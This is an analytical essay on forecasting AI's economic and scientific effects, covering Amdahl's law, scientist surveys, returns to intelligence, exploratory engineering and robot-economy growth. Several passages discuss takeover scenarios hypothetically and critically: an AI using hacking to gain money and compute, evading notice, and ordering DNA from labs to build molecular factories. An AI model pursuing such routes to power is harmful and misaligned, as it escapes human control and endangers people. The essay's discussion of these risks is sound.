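Almost every industry uses software, so superhuman programming should have wider effects than superhuman performance in the other fields. AI agents can already rewrite very large programs quickly. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a tool for web developers with about 535,000 lines of code, to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, and that the new version has more than 800,000 lines. The engineer who did most of the work said the AI cost about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

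Rewriting a program is an unusually good task for AI because the old version shows what the new one should do, and an agent can compare the two automatically. Nobody can check a new hospital records system that way. Programmers can test whether it crashes, but only doctors and nurses can find out whether it suits their work, and they may have to change how they work to benefit from it. A rewrite also gives customers much the same program as before, so it can save programmers a lot of time without changing much for anyone else.

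The greatest effect so far may be on AI research, which is largely programming and is already moving faster with AI's help. In the rest of the economy, cheap software has not yet raised productivity growth noticeably above its long-run average.

### The arithmetic of partial speed-up

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that making one part of a computer's work faster has a limited effect on the whole. If a stage takes a share *p* of a project's time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes

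1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. This is now known as Amdahl's law. Suppose that a research project takes 100 days, including 20 days of data analysis. If AI makes the analysis instantaneous, the project still takes 80 days, so it is only 1.25 times as fast.

| Share of the project's time | Whole project if the stage is twice as fast | If it is ten times as fast | If it is instantaneous |
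|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 times as fast | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 20 |

Superhuman speed has its largest effect where AI can already do almost everything. If AI takes over a stage that accounts for only 20% of a project's time, the project finishes about as quickly whether AI is ten times as fast as people or a million times. If the stage accounts for 95% of the time, completing it instantly makes the whole project almost three times as fast as a tenfold speedup would.

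*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Almost all of those who answered a survey expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, most often because it would help them finish research tasks faster. Whether they are right depends on how much of the time needed to make a discovery is spent on those tasks.

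### What scientists report

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Someone who now does 40 hours' work in 33 is about 1.2 times as fast, which is close to Amdahl's result for a stage that takes 20% of the time.

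People use some of the time AI saves them to check its work. Codreanu told Hall that almost nine in ten of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Gamble (2026), who interviewed Codreanu for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports that the burden is heaviest in health and the life sciences. Checking in these fields often means doing the experiment.

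About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection, over the past two years. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. If a laboratory can test only ten hypotheses a month and AI helps its staff think of fifteen, for example, the backlog grows by five a month.

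A larger choice of hypotheses could still be valuable if it lets scientists choose better ones. Suppose that designing molecules takes 20% of a project's time and testing them takes 80%, because the team has to test ten to find one that works. If AI makes design instantaneous, the project becomes 1.25 times as fast. If the designs are also good enough that the team needs to test only five, testing takes half as long and the project becomes 2.5 times as fast. Amdahl's law still holds, but AI has shortened the testing stage even though it can't do the testing itself.

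The survey can't show whether this is happening. Codreanu told Gamble that his team did not measure the quality of the hypotheses, although he suspects that many are worth testing. About half of the scientists said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, which might succeed more often but teach them less. Frequent users of AI may be overrepresented because the researchers recruited participants through online panels. The participants also estimated their own savings.

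Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses about 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), its economic model suggests that current AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. If AI fully automated every step that isn't physical, output in those fields could rise as much as 15- or 16-fold. If the model works like Amdahl's law, 6 or 7% of the work would remain unautomated. The gains are smaller in biology and chemistry, where Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work limits progress. Anthropic's researchers present these figures as scenarios that depend on the model's assumptions, not as forecasts.

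### Can narrow ability transform society?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that AI could transform society without matching people at everything. They define three levels of transformative AI, from narrowly to radically transformative. All three require a practically irreversible change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Nuclear weapons permanently changed warfare without changing most other work. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought AI surveillance or swarms of armed drones could have similar effects without further technical advances.

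A change may not stay within the sector where it begins. Mass surveillance might begin as a change in policing, but it would affect almost every part of life if it kept an authoritarian government in power for generations. People therefore can't grade a technology just from what it does. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone raise this problem, and define the grades by potential effects because nobody can be certain of the actual effects beforehand. Their scheme is more useful for stating a forecast clearly than for making one, but it does establish that the range of a system's abilities and the range of its effects are separate questions.

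Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many specialised AI services could together do everything people expect of a superintelligence, without any single system that has all the abilities or pursues goals of its own. One service might design a circuit, another might test it and a third might write the software. The most important service would be one that develops new services, because it would let people fill gaps as they found them. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of AI researchers, defines transformative AI in a way that would include such a collection if it replaced people in at least half of economically useful work. That is a fairly low threshold, since automating half of the work might only double output.

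Since 2019, the leading AI companies have concentrated on general models that can program, translate and prove theorems, partly because a model can use what it learns from one task in another. Drexler's argument may still hold despite this, because it is about dividing up the work, and one general model can provide many separate services. Specialised systems also remain in use. Codreanu and colleagues listed more than 2,600 specialised models for science and found that scientists used them about as often as AI coding assistants. Scientists used general models mostly for programming, analysis and writing, and specialised ones to make predictions and generate data within a field.

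A harder problem for Drexler is that a collection of services is limited by the services it lacks. Even with a thousand excellent services for designing drugs, new drugs would still have to wait for trials. He would reply that AI can develop the missing services too, but that works only if the obstacle is a lack of ability, not the time an experiment takes or the need for someone's permission.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six strategically important tasks: improving intelligence, planning, influencing people, hacking, developing technology and producing wealth. A system far better than everyone else at one of these might use it to acquire the others. The clearest route starts with improving intelligence, since a system that could redesign itself might give itself whatever abilities it lacked. A system that excelled only at planning might instead arrange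 for human researchers to improve it. On this view, skill at chess is harmless because nobody can use it to gain anything else, while skill at hacking could bring money and computing power.

Results from 2026 give some reason to doubt that one strength leads so easily to others. AI has surpassed the best mathematicians at some of their hardest problems, but this has not made it good at running a laboratory or judging philosophical arguments. Bostrom could answer that mathematics is not on his list of such strengths. Programming and AI research are closer to what is on the list, and in those fields one ability does seem to be helping to produce others, although so far under human direction.

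His argument also depends on how far ahead the system is. If several companies have similar models, defenders can use AI to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker exploits them. HAWK's designers, for example, had time to withdraw it. A small lead may still be enough where attackers can act at once but defenders need years. Even then, an attacker would need chips, electricity and time to turn stolen money into better AI, and would have to avoid being noticed.

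Second Thoughts argues that the largest changes require general ability. When past inventions took over one job, people could move to another, but they could no longer do so if AI became more adaptable than people and could learn the new jobs first. The essay compares AI's adaptability to the infectiousness of a virus. If each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, the outbreak dies out, but if each infects 1.1, it can spread through a whole population. Similarly, small improvements in AI's adaptability might have little effect until one crosses a threshold and has a very large effect.

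Steam engines helped to bring about the industrial revolution without any general ability, which is an obvious objection to the threshold view. Supporters of that view can reply that people supplied whatever the engines lacked, and that this kept the pace of change within what people could manage. The reply is plausible for a change as large as the rise of humans, the case discussed in the essay. But it does not show that smaller changes need general ability, and "transformative AI" in Karnofsky's sense requires a change only as large as the industrial revolution.

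It is also unclear whether AI is becoming more adaptable or just better at more tasks. A reader commenting on the essay described his father's attempts to transcribe handwritten documents with AI. One model produced gibberish and couldn't have been taught to do much better, but a later model was good enough to be useful. A person would have learned to read the handwriting with practice. If AI can take on new work only when a company releases a new model, people may keep their advantage in unfamiliar situations for longer than test scores suggest.

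Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people on different sides could make more progress by choosing a specific technology and working out what it would take to build. Researchers would define the technology precisely, assume a certain number of AI workers with stated abilities and equipment, and estimate how long those workers would take to build it. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did something similar in 1903, when he calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did.

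Nobody may know which abilities future AI will have, especially if they remain uneven, but Epoch AI argues that a simplified case can still be informative. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build a technology within a few years, then a billion better ones could too. For AI with only some of those abilities, researchers could remove one ability at a time and estimate how much longer the job would take. If removing skilled laboratory work adds twenty years and removing advanced mathematics adds one, forecasters would learn more about that technology from progress in robotics than from another famous proof.

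## How much can intelligence achieve without more time, experiments and materials?

Even an AI that surpassed people at every kind of thinking would have to wait for cells to grow and for builders to finish its laboratories. How much it could achieve depends on the returns to intelligence when other resources stay fixed. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives the example of an air force, which gains little from hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes. People who expect AI to remake the world within a few years think a shortage of intelligence is what limits progress on most important problems, while sceptics think the limit is usually something else.

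### The case for high returns

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at all intellectual work would be better at designing machines, and could start an "intelligence explosion". *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes three possible outcomes. In a "fizzle", each further gain needs exponentially more effort. For example, if each tenfold increase in computing power adds one step of ability, a millionfold increase adds only six. In a "combustion", AI gradually takes over more of the world's research and work, and economic growth speeds up. In an "explosion", one AI improves itself so quickly that it becomes far more capable than everyone else.

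Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion, and much of his evidence comes from human evolution. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees', yet only humans have built cities and visited the Moon. He thinks most of the difference comes from how the brains work, not from their size. Our ancestors' brains improved over about five million years, and he sees no sign that each improvement took much longer than the one before. The brain also uses about 20% of the body's energy. If the benefits of extra brainpower had shrunk quickly, ancestors who put that energy into their immune systems instead would have left more children.

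However, this is evidence about survival, and a person can gain a lot from being slightly cleverer than their rivals without inventing anything. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman point out in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that hunter-gatherers had the same brains as the people who made the scientific revolution. In their view, Isaac Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and had more of other people's work to build on. If so, much of the gap between humans and apes comes from our ability to pass on knowledge. Yudkowsky recognises that it is hard to divide the credit between intelligence and accumulated knowledge. But the objection does not clearly favour low returns for AI, because what one AI system has learned can be copied to a million others.

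Yudkowsky's scenario has since been partly tested. He imagined an AI that worked out how to predict the shapes of proteins, emailed DNA sequences to laboratories that offered results within 72 hours, and used the resulting proteins to build microscopic factories. AlphaFold 2 largely solved the prediction problem in 2020, and no such factories followed. This does not refute him, because his AI could also design new molecular machines, which AlphaFold 2 could not do. But it does suggest that the step from a prediction to a working machine is larger than his scenario implies.

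Ajeya Cotra also expects very fast change. She told Wiblin (2026) that she expects AI to surpass the best humans in the early 2030s at every task people can do remotely by computer. Within another year or two, she said, AI might be able to run chip factories, do repairs and gather raw materials without human labour. Epoch AI quotes her as saying that "a year or two" after such AI arrives, it will probably develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light.

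Cotra's main historical argument concerns economic growth. In 3000 BC the economy grew by perhaps 0.1% a year and took about 700 years to double. The economies of the richest countries now grow by about 2% a year and double in 35 years. She attributes the acceleration to a loop in which more people had more ideas, some ideas produced more food, and the food supported more people. AI and robots could restart the loop, because factories can make them much faster than families can raise children. People who expect slower change reply that growth has stayed near 2% for 150 years, through electricity, radio, computers and the internet.

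### Kelly on "thinkism"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, on his blog The Technium, he imagines people recognising the first smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, and says that not much would happen the next day. No one can find out how cells age just by reading the existing research, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles. AI could speed up a computer simulation of a cell, but researchers would have to check it against real cells, which take days or months to respond.

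Kelly (2017) listed the idea that superintelligence could solve most of our problems among assumptions that he said had no evidence behind them. His argument works well against an instant transformation but is less relevant to what could happen over ten or twenty years, and Kelly himself expects AI to speed up discovery, perhaps significantly. Yudkowsky would add that an intelligent planner looks for ways round a delay. It might improve its software instead of waiting for a new chip factory, or choose an experiment that answers several questions at once.

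### Amodei's middle position

Amodei rejects both extremes. He asks what would hold back an AI that is cleverer than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The table lists his five limiting factors, with his examples of what intelligence might do about them over time.

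| Limiting factor | Example | Possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Animal experiments take months | Learn the same things from cells in a dish |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have more theories than data to test them | Help build a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Very little |
| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and rules for drug trials | Improve how trials work, within the law |
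| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

For biology, he estimates that such AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that more talent could make these discoveries at least ten times as frequent. His evidence is that the same few people often make several of them, and that many could have come earlier. For example, scientists knew in the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR gene editing, but took another 25 years to see how to use it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a similar estimate for technology in general, a century of progress in a decade.

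Hindsight may make the CRISPR example look more convincing than it should. Biologists in 1990 knew many curious facts about bacteria, but not which one would matter. An AI might have worked that out by reasoning, but if it had needed to test thousands of candidates in a laboratory, greater intelligence would have helped less. A few people make several discoveries each, which could reflect better-funded laboratories as well as skill.

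Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, although both would be at least a hundredfold speed-up. He is sceptical because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. If a treatment needs five rounds of experiments and each takes a year, it will take five years however many laboratories are working. More laboratories could develop a thousand treatments at the same time, but they could not finish any of them in a year.

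Amodei expects clinical trials to become less of an obstacle as drugs improve. Many trials are slow because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need a great many patients to detect the benefit. A drug with three times the effect usually needs about a ninth as many patients. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. Treatments for ageing would be harder to test, and Amodei notes that scientists might double the human lifespan within ten years without yet knowing it.

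Some of Amodei's forecasts need more than a tenfold speed-up of past trends. He says that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year and that a reduction of 95% or more seems possible. At 2% a year, death rates would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100 years, and would take almost 150 years to fall by 95%. AI would have to find treatments that beat this trend, which is possible but is a separate assumption from the tenfold speed-up. Amodei also runs a company that sells AI, although he presents his figures as guesses.

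Human constraints may weaken if the work moves away from people. Second Thoughts accepts that regulation and politics will slow AI down, but only "for a while". It imagines 10,000 robots landing on the asteroid Ceres in 2055, where they need no permits and threaten no one's job. If they double in number every year for ten years and then every six months, there are about ten trillion of them by 2075. The arithmetic is right, but the scenario assumes that the first robots can make everything they need from an asteroid, including computer chips, and can correct their own mistakes. A reader of the essay raised the point about mistakes, and a sceptic like Kelly would surely question the rest.

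### Chaos and the limits of prediction

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially until a forecast becomes useless. Let *e* be the error at the start, *E* the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, and *d* the time in which errors double. The forecast then stays useful for

*d* × log₂(*E*/*e*)

Measuring the present a thousand times more accurately divides *e* by 1,000. Since log₂(1,000) is about 10, this extends the forecast by only about ten doubling times. If errors double every two days, that is 20 days, and a millionfold improvement adds 40. Extending the forecast by a year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more accurate. More intelligence alone would not supply those measurements, because better analysis cannot recover details that no instrument recorded.

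A problem resembles the weather if its answer depends on details that nobody can measure well enough. The exact path of a storm next spring is one example. The outcome of an election in twenty years is probably another, although no one has shown that politics follows the same equation.

Engineers can choose designs that do not depend on detailed predictions. The designer of a bridge can plan for the strongest wind it could face, plus a margin of safety, without knowing when each gust will arrive. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a weather forecast by measuring the temperature and correcting it. Doctors can vaccinate people against a disease even when they cannot predict how an epidemic will spread. Intelligence can therefore be very useful in a world that is hard to predict, provided it can be used to find robust designs or to correct errors along the way.

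Barak and Edelman apply the idea of chaos to long-term planning. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of scientific discovery, where people can judge each piece of work soon after it is finished. They expect a much smaller advantage in running a company or a country, because nobody can foresee the effects of a strategy over many years. In their terms, an "AI engineer" would be much more useful than an "AI CEO". They also doubt that superior intelligence makes someone irresistibly persuasive, since adults often fail to persuade a child to give up a toy.

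Barak and Edelman take part of their evidence from Swedish army entrance examinations. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored 1.2 above, but the company leaders earned about three times as much. Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% if the ability to process information were the key to leadership. But the scores cover only the range of human ability, so they are weak evidence about an AI far outside it. Company leaders also need experience and contacts, which may hide the benefit of higher scores.

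A planner may not need to see far ahead to do well in the long run. If two investors start with the same amount and one earns 1% a month more than the other, that investor will have 3.3 times as much money after ten years, without predicting anything beyond the next month. One reader of their essay objected that an AI would need to find only one strategy that gave it a large advantage. Another pointed out that scientists plan for the long term too. Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology, well before anyone knew that it would work.

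Barak and Edelman could reply that people with good short-term AI can use the investor's method too. Their main concern is whether AI could take control from people, so they compare an AI leader with a human leader who has AI engineers and advisers. If they are right, people may stay in charge, but AI engineers could still change civilisation a great deal, because greater intelligence can add little to planning and still add a lot to technology.

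### How hard are the technologies themselves?

Estimates of the returns to intelligence in general do not show how long any particular machine would take to build. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, published in Epoch AI's newsletter in July 2026, JS Denain and Anson Ho divide the case for radical change within a few years into two claims. The first, which they find plausible, is that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research. The second is that AI good enough to do this could build almost anything in a couple of years, and they think hardly anyone has examined that claim. A nuclear weapon is harder to make than an axe, and a Dyson sphere, a vast structure for capturing a star's light, might be harder still.

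Economic models don't predict which technologies will become possible. Even if we knew that AI would make the world economy a hundred times larger, we would not know whether people could upload their minds to computers or travel to other stars.

Epoch AI proposes defining one technology, stating assumptions about the AI workers and estimating how long they would take to develop it. The technology might be a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onwards. Researchers might assume that AI can replace any remote worker and that each AI worker needs one H100, a widely used AI chip. They would then vary the assumptions, for instance by making the workers think a hundred times faster, to see how much the estimate changes.

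The energy needed for the "near-light-speed spacecraft" in Cotra's forecast depends greatly on how the term is defined, since a one-tonne craft and a one-gram craft would both qualify. By Einstein's formula for kinetic energy, a one-tonne craft at 90% of the speed of light carries roughly as much energy as all the world's power stations generate in a year. A one-gram craft carries a millionth as much, which a large nuclear reactor produces in less than a day and a half. Neither figure includes the energy lost in launching the craft or whatever is needed to stop it, and no amount of intelligence can reduce the energy that a given mass needs to reach that speed.

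### Rockets, satellites and interstellar probes

Exploratory engineering means using known physics to work out what a machine could do before anyone is able to build it. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on space travel is a classic example. A rocket moves by throwing exhaust backwards, and it gets lighter as it burns fuel. His equation says that, without gravity or air resistance,

change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at the start / mass at the end)

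where ln is the natural logarithm. A rocket needs to reach about 11.2 kilometres a second to escape the Earth's gravity. Burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres a second, so each tonne that escapes requires about 12 tonnes at launch. If the exhaust leaves at only 1 kilometre a second, roughly what gunpowder can manage, each tonne requires about 73,000 tonnes at launch. Tsiolkovsky could therefore conclude that liquid fuels might work and gunpowder would not.

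Tsiolkovsky could not have used his rocket equation to work out when a rocket would first reach space. That happened in 1944 with the V-2, which the German army had paid for because it wanted a weapon. It would also have been wrong to rule out all solid fuels because gunpowder was too weak, since chemists later developed better ones that could put satellites into orbit. A calculation that something is impossible applies only to the materials and designs it covers.

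Arthur C. Clarke used similar reasoning for communications satellites in 1945, about 19 years before they were in place. A satellite above the equator that circles the Earth once a day stays over the same spot. The Moon, about 384,000 kilometres away, takes 27.3 days to go round. The cube of an orbit's size is proportional to the square of the time it takes, so a satellite in a one-day orbit has to be about a ninth as far from the Earth's centre as the Moon is, or about 36,000 kilometres above the ground. Three satellites at this height can relay signals almost everywhere except near the poles. Clarke was right about the orbit, but he imagined crewed space stations, whereas the real satellites were small and automatic.

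Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg applied the method to a much more ambitious project, colonising every reachable galaxy. They combined a 1980s design for a self-copying probe with a procedure for taking planets apart for materials and energy, and argued that humanity could launch the project within decades. Such plans are conceivable because the probes copy themselves. If each probe builds two more, the 37th generation has over 130 billion members, enough for every star in a galaxy of 100 billion. But the physics of launching a probe is much better understood than how to build a machine that can reproduce itself on an unfamiliar planet, and the conclusion depends on assuming that such a machine can be built.

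Epoch AI admits that it chose Tsiolkovsky and Clarke because they were right. A fair test would include all the designs from their time that looked equally sound on paper, and nobody has collected them. Such a test would also be hard to score. A design counts as a success once someone builds it, but one that nobody has built may be impossible, too expensive or just early. Engineers have published detailed ideas for molecular factories since the 1980s, and we still can't say whether to count them as successes or failures.

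### How fast could a robot economy double?

Epoch AI knows of only one public example of exploratory engineering that begins with explicit assumptions about AI. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, asked how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. He started from existing technology and used American government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate how quickly machines could produce more machines. If all output were reinvested, production could double in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

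The economy grows much more slowly now partly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and because extra factories are of little use without workers to run them. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock doing work that now pays $30 an hour. If the owners reinvested only half of the output, production would still double every 20 months.

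Growth would be slower at first because today's economy makes few robots and machine tools. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. If those figures are right, Cotra's timetable of a year or two is probably too short for technologies that need a lot of new industry. A one-gram spacecraft or a nanotechnology laboratory might not need much, but a one-tonne spacecraft would.

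Binder then asked how much faster growth could be with better technology. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* gives his estimate for solar power. An energy system cannot reproduce itself faster than it produces the energy needed to make another. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day. After ten days, it has produced enough energy to make another panel. If all the energy goes into making more panels, the number of panels grows continuously at a rate of a tenth a day and doubles in about seven days.

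Large solar installations today take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them, largely because manufacturers make the panels heavy enough to last 25 years. Binder's panel is a thin plastic film that robots roll out over the ground and staple down, and it has to last only one year. The table shows his results for a system with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines.

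| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make panels, batteries and power lines | 7 days |
| Also the time that materials spend in processing | 9 days |
| Also the factories and the time needed to build them | 16 days |

Even with delays of up to 12 days at every link in the supply chain, the doubling time would be no more than about a month. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also suggests that physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks, though only after slower stages in which AI directs human workers and then robot factories.

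The solar estimate relies on parts that nobody has yet proved at this scale. Its light-absorbing layers use a type of cell that manufacturers do not yet mass-produce, and researchers have tested the battery catalyst for hundreds of hours, but it would need to last a year. Binder also used Claude to help design the system and estimate how small its factories could be. For most of the largest items, these factories would recoup the energy put into them faster than comparable factories do today, up to about three times as fast.

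An economy also needs more than energy. In a version of the 2017 calculation with factories running at emergency rates, free energy would shorten the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because steel and machine tools would then limit growth. Robots and computer chips need longer supply chains than solar panels do, and Binder finds it harder to calculate how quickly their production could grow.

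### Possibility and likelihood

Much of the disagreement about Binder's work concerns his starting assumption that AI can do all the work people do. He argues that if one task in twenty still needed people, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone else could move to that task. He accepts that governments might restrict robots, but thinks some country would allow them because doing so would make it so much richer. His tables provide no evidence for this political judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, could accept every figure in the tables and still doubt that anyone will build such an economy soon.

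Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about his work in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". A minimum doubling time of 16 days is compatible with an actual doubling time of two months or thirty years, or with nobody ever building the system. The 16-day limit also applies to only one design. Some algae double every couple of hours, and Binder cannot rule out an energy system based on nanotechnology that doubles in several days.

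Such calculations can still correct a forecast. Anyone who claims that a solar-powered economy could double overnight has to explain which part of the design they would change, while a critic who thinks rapid doubling is physically impossible has to find a mistake in the calculations. To predict when rapid doubling might happen, a forecaster would also have to estimate when AI will be able to run the factories and whether their owners will want to spend the output on more factories.

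## What can still be said about the long run, and how can people act on it?

Binder's calculation supports a claim about what is possible, which is usually easier to defend than a claim about what will happen or when. AI forecasts often combine claims of different strength, and people can accept some while doubting others.

| Claim about | Example | What supports it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
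| Possibility | A solar-powered economy could double in weeks | Physics and engineering | Nobody may ever build it |
| Direction | AI will do more of the world's research in 2035 than it does now | A trend that has lasted for years | Trends can stop, as nuclear power's did |
| Conditional effect | If people must still do a tenth of the work, output can rise at most tenfold | An economic model | The model may leave out something important |
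| Size | AI will add one percentage point to annual growth | Comparisons with earlier technologies | Nobody has measured the main bottlenecks |
| Date | AI will outperform people at every task by 2047 | Surveys and extrapolated trends | A small change in the assumed pace moves the date by years |

Sarma and colleagues rank the evidence in a similar way. They are most confident about the growth of computing power and investment and about the shift to earlier dates among forecasters, and least confident about particular dates and forecasts of economic effects. But they also point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so several groups may have moved their dates earlier for the same mistaken reason.

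The order in the table has exceptions. For example, we can safely predict that nobody will win a prize for the Navier–Stokes proof before September 2028, because of the Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year rule. It is much harder to predict whether AI will raise or lower total employment, although that involves only the direction of the change.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar distinction between "easy calls" and "hard calls" in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think it is an easy call that AI much smarter than people would be lethally dangerous, but a hard call when it will arrive. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard helped to warn the American government about nuclear weapons, but he could not have told it that the first one would be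 ready in six years.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that not knowing when a technology will arrive is different from knowing that it is far away. In October 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years to develop, and the Wright brothers flew about two months later. Between 2021 and 2023, the typical forecast on Metaculus for the arrival of general AI moved from 2049 to 2037 to 2033. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people have to act while the date is still uncertain, because there may be no further warning.

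That conclusion is reasonable if the danger is as clear as they think, but critics dispute that. The comparison with Szilard is weaker than it looks. By 1939, experiments had shown that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, which could split other nuclei. Even so, the letter Szilard drafted for Albert Einstein to sign called a powerful bomb conceivable but "much less certain" than a chain reaction. Researchers have no comparable measurement from which to predict what a superhuman AI would do.

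The "easy" call also depends on separate judgements that people can build such AI, that somebody will, that its makers will fail to control it, and that nobody will be able to stop it. Barak and Edelman dispute the last because they expect people with AI tools to keep most of their advantage in long-term strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei objects to treating AI as having a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends heavily on how developers train and test their systems and on whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. Given this disagreement, Yudkowsky and Soares need to defend each judgement, and they cannot do this by showing that forecasters get dates wrong. The disagreement does not prove them wrong, since eminent physicists mistakenly dismissed atomic power in the 1930s.

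### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that some parts of the future are impossible to predict, however good the method. The growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and people cannot know today what they will discover only tomorrow, because then they would already have discovered it. So they cannot predict the parts of history that depend on those discoveries. In an example that the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre credits to Popper, someone in the Stone Age predicts the invention of the wheel, but has to describe a wheel to explain the prediction and so invents it in the process.

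Popper still accepted some forecasts about society, such as economists' predictions that certain things will happen under certain conditions. People can also predict that somebody will find an answer without knowing the answer themselves. For example, the experts who forecast whether AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem did not need to know the proof.

Popper's argument therefore applies more strongly to forecasts of AI's effects than to forecasts of its abilities. A panel can estimate when AI will produce new ideas in physics, but it cannot predict what people will build with ideas nobody has had yet. The more research AI does, the more the future depends on such ideas. A superhuman AI would face the same limit, because it could not know its own discoveries in advance.

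### Forecasts that change what people do

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the earlier example of Moore's law, which Gordon Moore himself called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. The industry began to plan around this rate, and companies that expected their rivals to keep up with it had to do so too.

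Forecasts of danger can have the opposite effect. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, became known for a scenario in which AI development soon went disastrously wrong. By July 2026 the group was proposing a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies should slow down so that safety work could catch up.

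On 30 November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks so that it had more time to improve its security and to make its models behave as people intend. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident caused the delay.

The six-week delay to one training run may make very little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate comes from a very uncertain model of how AI speeds up AI research, but the delay need not set the whole field back by six weeks, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors are still training their own models.

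The announcement could matter more if it influences other companies or governments. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious about negotiating a slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. People who forecast AI in 2035 therefore also have to forecast which view will prevail.

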